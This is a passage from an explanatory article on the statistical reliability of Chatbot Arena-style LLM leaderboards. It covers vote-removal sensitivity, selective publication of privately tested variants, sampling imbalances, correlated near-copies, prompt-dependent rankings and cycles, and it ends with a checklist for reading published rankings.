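These calculations assume independent votes, but one person may cast many votes, and prompts recur. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, received 197,217 single-turn conversations through the platform and removed an average of 20% as exact or near duplicates. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that the variance of vote counts around a fitted statistical model was 1.71 times what independent votes would produce in data up to August 2024, and 1.13 times in a 2025 release. Standard errors should therefore be 31% and 6% larger, respectively. Some of the excess variance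 may arise because the statistical model fits poorly, rather than from repeated voters and prompts, but a plain binomial interval is too narrow in either case.

### A few votes that decide the leader

Huang and colleagues looked for a very small set of votes whose removal would change the top of a ranking. Trying every possible set is impossible with tens of thousands of votes, so they use a shortcut:

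1. Take a model inside the top group and one outside it, starting with the closest pair.
2. Estimate how much the gap between them would change without each vote, using a linear approximation.
3. Remove the votes that do most to support the current order, fit the model again and check whether the order has reversed.

The new fit in step 3 confirms every reported reversal. The approximation can still miss a reversal, so a ranking that passes may still be unstable.

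| Data | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by a language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, votes by a language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| Professional tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

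On Chatbot Arena, the two votes were defeats of GPT-4-1106-preview by Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. If a model loses a vote it was predicted to win with probability p, removing that vote raises its θ by roughly p divided by the sum of p(1 − p) over all its votes, so surprising defeats have the most influence. For a model with 5,000 fairly even votes, removing two defeats with p = 0.95 adds only 0.26 points, while the gap between two such models has a standard error of about 7 points. The two GPT-4 versions were evidently almost level, and an ordinary interval would also have shown a tie.

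Worst-case removal differs from sampling error, though. If there are only two models and one leads by 10 points, the leader wins 51.4% of votes and loses 48.6%, a surplus of 2.9% of all votes. Deleting that many of its wins removes the lead, while deleting a random 2.9% of votes would hardly matter. The share needed is the same with 5,000 votes or 100,000, even though with 100,000 votes the lead is nine standard errors from zero. The removal share therefore measures how large a lead is compared with the disagreement among votes.

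Huang and colleagues also found cases where bootstrap intervals left a single model in first place, but removing a small share of votes ended its sole lead. This doesn't prove the intervals wrong, since they aren't designed to account for deliberate deletion. Worst-case analysis matters more if someone might rig the votes. Huang and colleagues cite work by Min and colleagues, in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million changed top rankings.

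Huang and colleagues attribute MT-bench's sturdiness to its expert voters and its 80 carefully designed questions. The expert voters can't be the whole reason, because the ranking was also fairly sturdy when a language model cast the votes. The number of models matters too. MT-bench compares six, so a typical model takes part in a third of all votes. Chatbot Arena had at least 45 models, and most of its votes involved neither of the top two, which makes any removal look small as a share of the total. But this explains only a small part of the nearly 800-fold difference. The main reason is probably that GPT-4 was well ahead of Claude-v1 on MT-bench. Huang and colleagues report that sensitivity depends on the gap in scores, and a large share of games also had to be removed to change the tennis ranking, which had no expert voters or designed questions.

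### Private tests and published winners

A score can also mislead when the public doesn't see a developer's other results. Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had submitted models to the platform. The team found that some developers could test several unreleased variants under false names and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the platform in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025.

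Picking a winner inflates its score even when all the variants are equally good. The highest of 10 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 27 is 2.0 above. With 1,000 votes per variant, the standard error is 11 points, so the best of 10 identical variants would score an average of 17 points too high, and the best of 27 would score 22 too high. Nobody outside Meta knows how the real variants scored or how they differed.

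Singh and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the intervals of the identical copies overlap, so their difference is ordinary noise. This is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise.

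The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated variants spread around 1,200 points and mention a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of spread, and the two figures do imply different standard deviations, of 65 and 27 points. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The formula for identical variants gives 14 points, or about 12 if a third of the votes are ties counted as half-wins, so luck alone could plausibly explain LMArena's figure.

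Real variants also differ in quality, so some of the gain from picking the top scorer can be real. Partial pooling estimates how much. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error is 11 points, the best of 10 will appear 23 points above average, of which about 10 are real and 13 are luck.

As LMArena adds, the luck disappears as fresh votes arrive, but only in proportion to their share of all votes. If a model had 2,000 votes before its release and gets 2,000 afterwards, half of the lucky excess remains in the combined score. Using only votes from after the release would remove it at once. Since September 2025, the platform has marked scores from anonymous tests as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. Its policy of the same month lets all developers test several variants, capacity permitting, and withdraw them.

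A private test can also help a developer tailor a model to the voters. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and added the public version separately (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training data that was 70% Arena prompts raised a small model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test derived from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on the MMLU exam fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed prompts and that a language model judges the answers. The experiment therefore shows that such data can help on similar prompts, but it does not measure how much any company gained on the leaderboard.

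### Unequal sampling and removed models

Singh and colleagues also compared how often models appeared. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data, Google 19.2%, and 83 models with published weights 29.7% between them. LMArena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often to give visitors better answers.

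Appearing more often makes a model's score more precise but does not by itself raise it. Developers benefit mainly from the prompts they can collect. The dispute over these shares is partly about definitions. LMArena puts the share for open models at 40.9% and objects to a figure of 8.8%, but the published paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for other models with published weights gives 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

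Of the 243 models, 205 had almost stopped appearing, although the platform's code listed only 47 as retired. Among models with published weights, 87.8% were inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. LMArena promised to mark retired models more clearly, and its later policy refers to a public list.

Retiring a model can distort a ranking when the prompts change. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two types of task, switching from the first type to the second halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the order of the models, because its old results came mostly from the first task. The size of the effect depends on their settings, in which one model beats another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. But prompts on Chatbot Arena did change, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

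Removing models can also break the links between those that remain. Ford proved in 1957 that finite scores exist only if, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. If old and new models are never compared, either directly or through other models, the votes contain no information about the gap between the two groups.

### Votes between near-copies

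All these problems can occur even if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Bakshi and colleagues tested whether it is, using 1.8 million votes on 129 models. They suspected that voters separate similar models more sharply than the scores predict. To measure this, they added a multiplier k for each type of pair:

log-odds of i beating j = k × (θ_i − θ_j)

Pairs of unrelated models have k = 1. After ties and rarely compared pairs were dropped, the estimate of k was 1.37 for versions of one model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other pairs from one developer. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but would be expected to win 60.3% based on the two models' results against common opponents. On the 400-point scale, these percentages correspond to leads of 105 and 73 points.

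Correlated noise may explain this. How much a voter likes an answer depends on the model's overall quality and on details such as tone and layout. If two answers have the same tone and layout, the effects of these details cancel out, and the difference in quality decides more votes. Pairing scenarios makes a comparison more precise for the same reason. Under a related statistical model with normally distributed noise, k = 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between versions, assuming no correlation between unrelated models.

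The size of the effect depends on how the analysis treats ties. Versions of one model tie in 44% of votes and unrelated models in 35%. Counting ties as half-wins, as Arena did, lowers the multiplier for versions of one model to 1.19. A statistical model with a separate probability for ties gives 1.21. In the newer data, with 135,634 votes, the estimates for the three types of pair are 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, and each interval reaches or nearly reaches 1. The main estimate for versions depends on only 17 pairs, even though the data contain 1.8 million votes.

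Correcting for relatedness hardly changed the ranking. Models moved by 2.2 points on average and 8 at most, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. Plain scores are therefore adequate for the overall order, but less so for a developer deciding whether a new version beats the old one. Direct votes between the two versions avoid this problem, and about 260 of them measure the win rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Applying the multipliers to later releases is less safe, because the gain in predicted win rates was too uncertain to confirm in the tests by Bakshi and colleagues.

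### Different orders for different prompts

Another assumption is that the gap between two models is the same for every prompt. Suppose that X beats Y in 64% of votes on coding prompts and loses 64% on writing prompts. With equal numbers of each, the models tie overall, although X leads by 100 points on coding and trails by 100 on writing. If coding prompts rise to 70% of the total and neither model changes, X wins 55.6% of votes and leads by 39 points.

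Avelar Menendez and colleagues, whose ranks for ten prompt categories came up earlier, replace each fixed score with a function of the prompt:

θ_i(x) = β_0i + β_i × x

Here x is a feature such as prompt length. Two models swap places at the length where their lines cross. In an example with five models and about 55,000 votes, the order changes as prompts get longer. Rank intervals are plotted for two of the models, GPT-4-1106 and Vicuna-7b. They are narrow for short prompts and wider for long ones, so the data support a clear order only for some prompts. The straight line is an assumption, and for very long prompts the result may depend more on that assumption than on votes.

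Arena publishes separate rankings for different kinds of prompt, such as coding and several occupations. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) also describes a leaderboard of "expert" prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. A narrower ranking is more relevant to a particular use but is based on fewer votes. If a category contains 5.5% of a model's votes, the standard error of the model's score in that category is more than four times as large as in the overall ranking.

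### A cycle that no score can represent

Differences between prompts can even produce a cycle, in which X usually beats Y, Y usually beats Z and Z usually beats X. In this constructed example, each kind of prompt gets a third of the votes, and all voters agree on how to rank the models for each kind.

| Kind of prompt (constructed data) | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | X | Y | Z |
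| Writing | Y | Z | X |
| Translation | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on coding and translation prompts, so it wins two thirds of the votes between them. Y also wins two thirds of its votes against Z, and Z wins two thirds against X. No single score per model can represent this, because X would have to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

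When some pairs have more votes than others, the scores rank the models. With 900 votes between X and Y and 90 for each of the other pairs, X leads Y by 102 points and Z lies halfway between them. These scores predict that X beats Z 57% of the time, but X wins only 33%. If Y and Z were compared most often instead, Y would rank first. More votes in the same proportions would narrow the intervals around the scores without revealing the problem.

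Strong cycles seem to be rare on Arena. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows cycles, using four extra parameters per language model, but it predicted new votes barely better than ordinary scores did. When direct results contradict the ranking, it therefore makes sense to check first whether chance could explain them.

### How Arena computes and displays ranks

LMArena's published software, *Arena-Rank*, fits a Bradley–Terry model and calculates a 95% interval for each score. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary chat sessions into battles between two models, and in May it began counting votes from these battles. It found that these votes favour the answer on the left and models from the same organization as the one used earlier in the conversation. For its text, vision, search and document rankings, Arena added a term for each bias to the log-odds, which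 should remove both biases from the scores. These battles also contain longer and harder prompts and more coding, which changes the mix of prompts behind the overall score. Arena also filters out voters with anomalous patterns.

Arena now shows a raw rank and a "rank spread" next to each score. The raw rank is the model's place when models are ordered by score. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose score intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. This is simpler than computing rank intervals from pairwise tests, but it has the drawbacks described earlier because it depends on which score intervals overlap.

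Arena describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can be misleading. Suppose three models have these intervals:

| Model (constructed data) | Score interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1,450–1,460 | 1–2 |
| R | 1,445–1,455 | 1–3 |
| Q | 1,439–1,449 | 2–3 |

P's whole interval lies above Q's, but the two models are tied by Arena's description because both of their rank spreads include rank 2. The spreads overlap only because R could rank above both or below both. To compare two models, a reader should use their scores and intervals instead of their rank spreads.

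### Checks on any published ranking

Most of these checks need only a leaderboard and a calculator:

1. Convert the lead into a win rate. Near an even split, each 10 points adds about 1.4 percentage points, which may be too little to matter even if the lead is real.
2. Combine the two intervals. If they extend a and b points on either side and the errors are unrelated, the lead should exceed √(a² + b²). With intervals of ±6 and ±8 points, it has to be more than 10. A pair picked out after looking at the whole table needs a larger lead.
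3. Look for direct votes between the two models, especially if one is a new version of the other. With 260 votes, the 95% interval for the win rate is about 6 percentage points on either side.
4. Find out when the votes came in. A "preliminary" score may include votes from private tests, and a retired model may have faced different prompts from its current neighbours.
5. Read the rules for ties and the list of adjustments before comparing scores from different leaderboards or dates. A lead of 50 points may not mean the same thing on both.
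6. Open the category closest to the intended use. If the order changes there, check whether the category has enough votes to support the change.
7. If the votes are public, refit the ranking after leaving out whole groups of them, such as all votes from one voter, one month or one language. Removing the two or three most damaging votes is also quick. Huang and colleagues needed less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.
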